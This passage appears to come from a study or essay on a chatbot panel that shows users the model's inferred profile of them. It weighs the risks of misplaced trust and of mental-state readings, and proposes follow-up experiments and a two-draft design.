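The comparison is imperfect because a driver with a faulty gauge eventually runs out of fuel and learns not to trust it, while a chatbot user rarely gets such a clear correction. If the panel shows "unknown" while the model is tailoring its answers, the user may be wrongly reassured. The panel may also show an assumption that has no effect on the reply if the probe only detects words such as "grandchildren".

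Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its user model, and some trusted it more when the panel described them correctly. But a chatbot can infer a user's age correctly and still give bad travel advice, so seeing an accurate profile might make people less careful about checking its answers.

The study can't show how serious this problem is, because no users saw false readings for comparison. A future experiment could show some users their real readings and others readings from a stranger's conversation, then ask both groups to predict how the chatbot's answers would change if they altered a trait. If both groups predicted equally well, that would suggest the real readings gave users little insight, however much they enjoyed them.

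Readings of a user's mental state carry an additional risk. Alice knows whether the panel has her gender right, but "anxious: 90%" might make her doubt that she is calm, even though the true chance that she is anxious could be closer to one in three. The panel should therefore show such a reading only if she asks for it, and the company should delete it afterwards.

A better design might show her two drafts instead of a score, one written on the assumption that she is nervous and one written without it, and let her choose. She could judge the drafts without accepting the chatbot's estimate of her mood. For the comparison to be honest, steering would have to change the assumed mood and leave other assumptions about her alone. The steering in the Belief Self-Distillation study often failed to do this.
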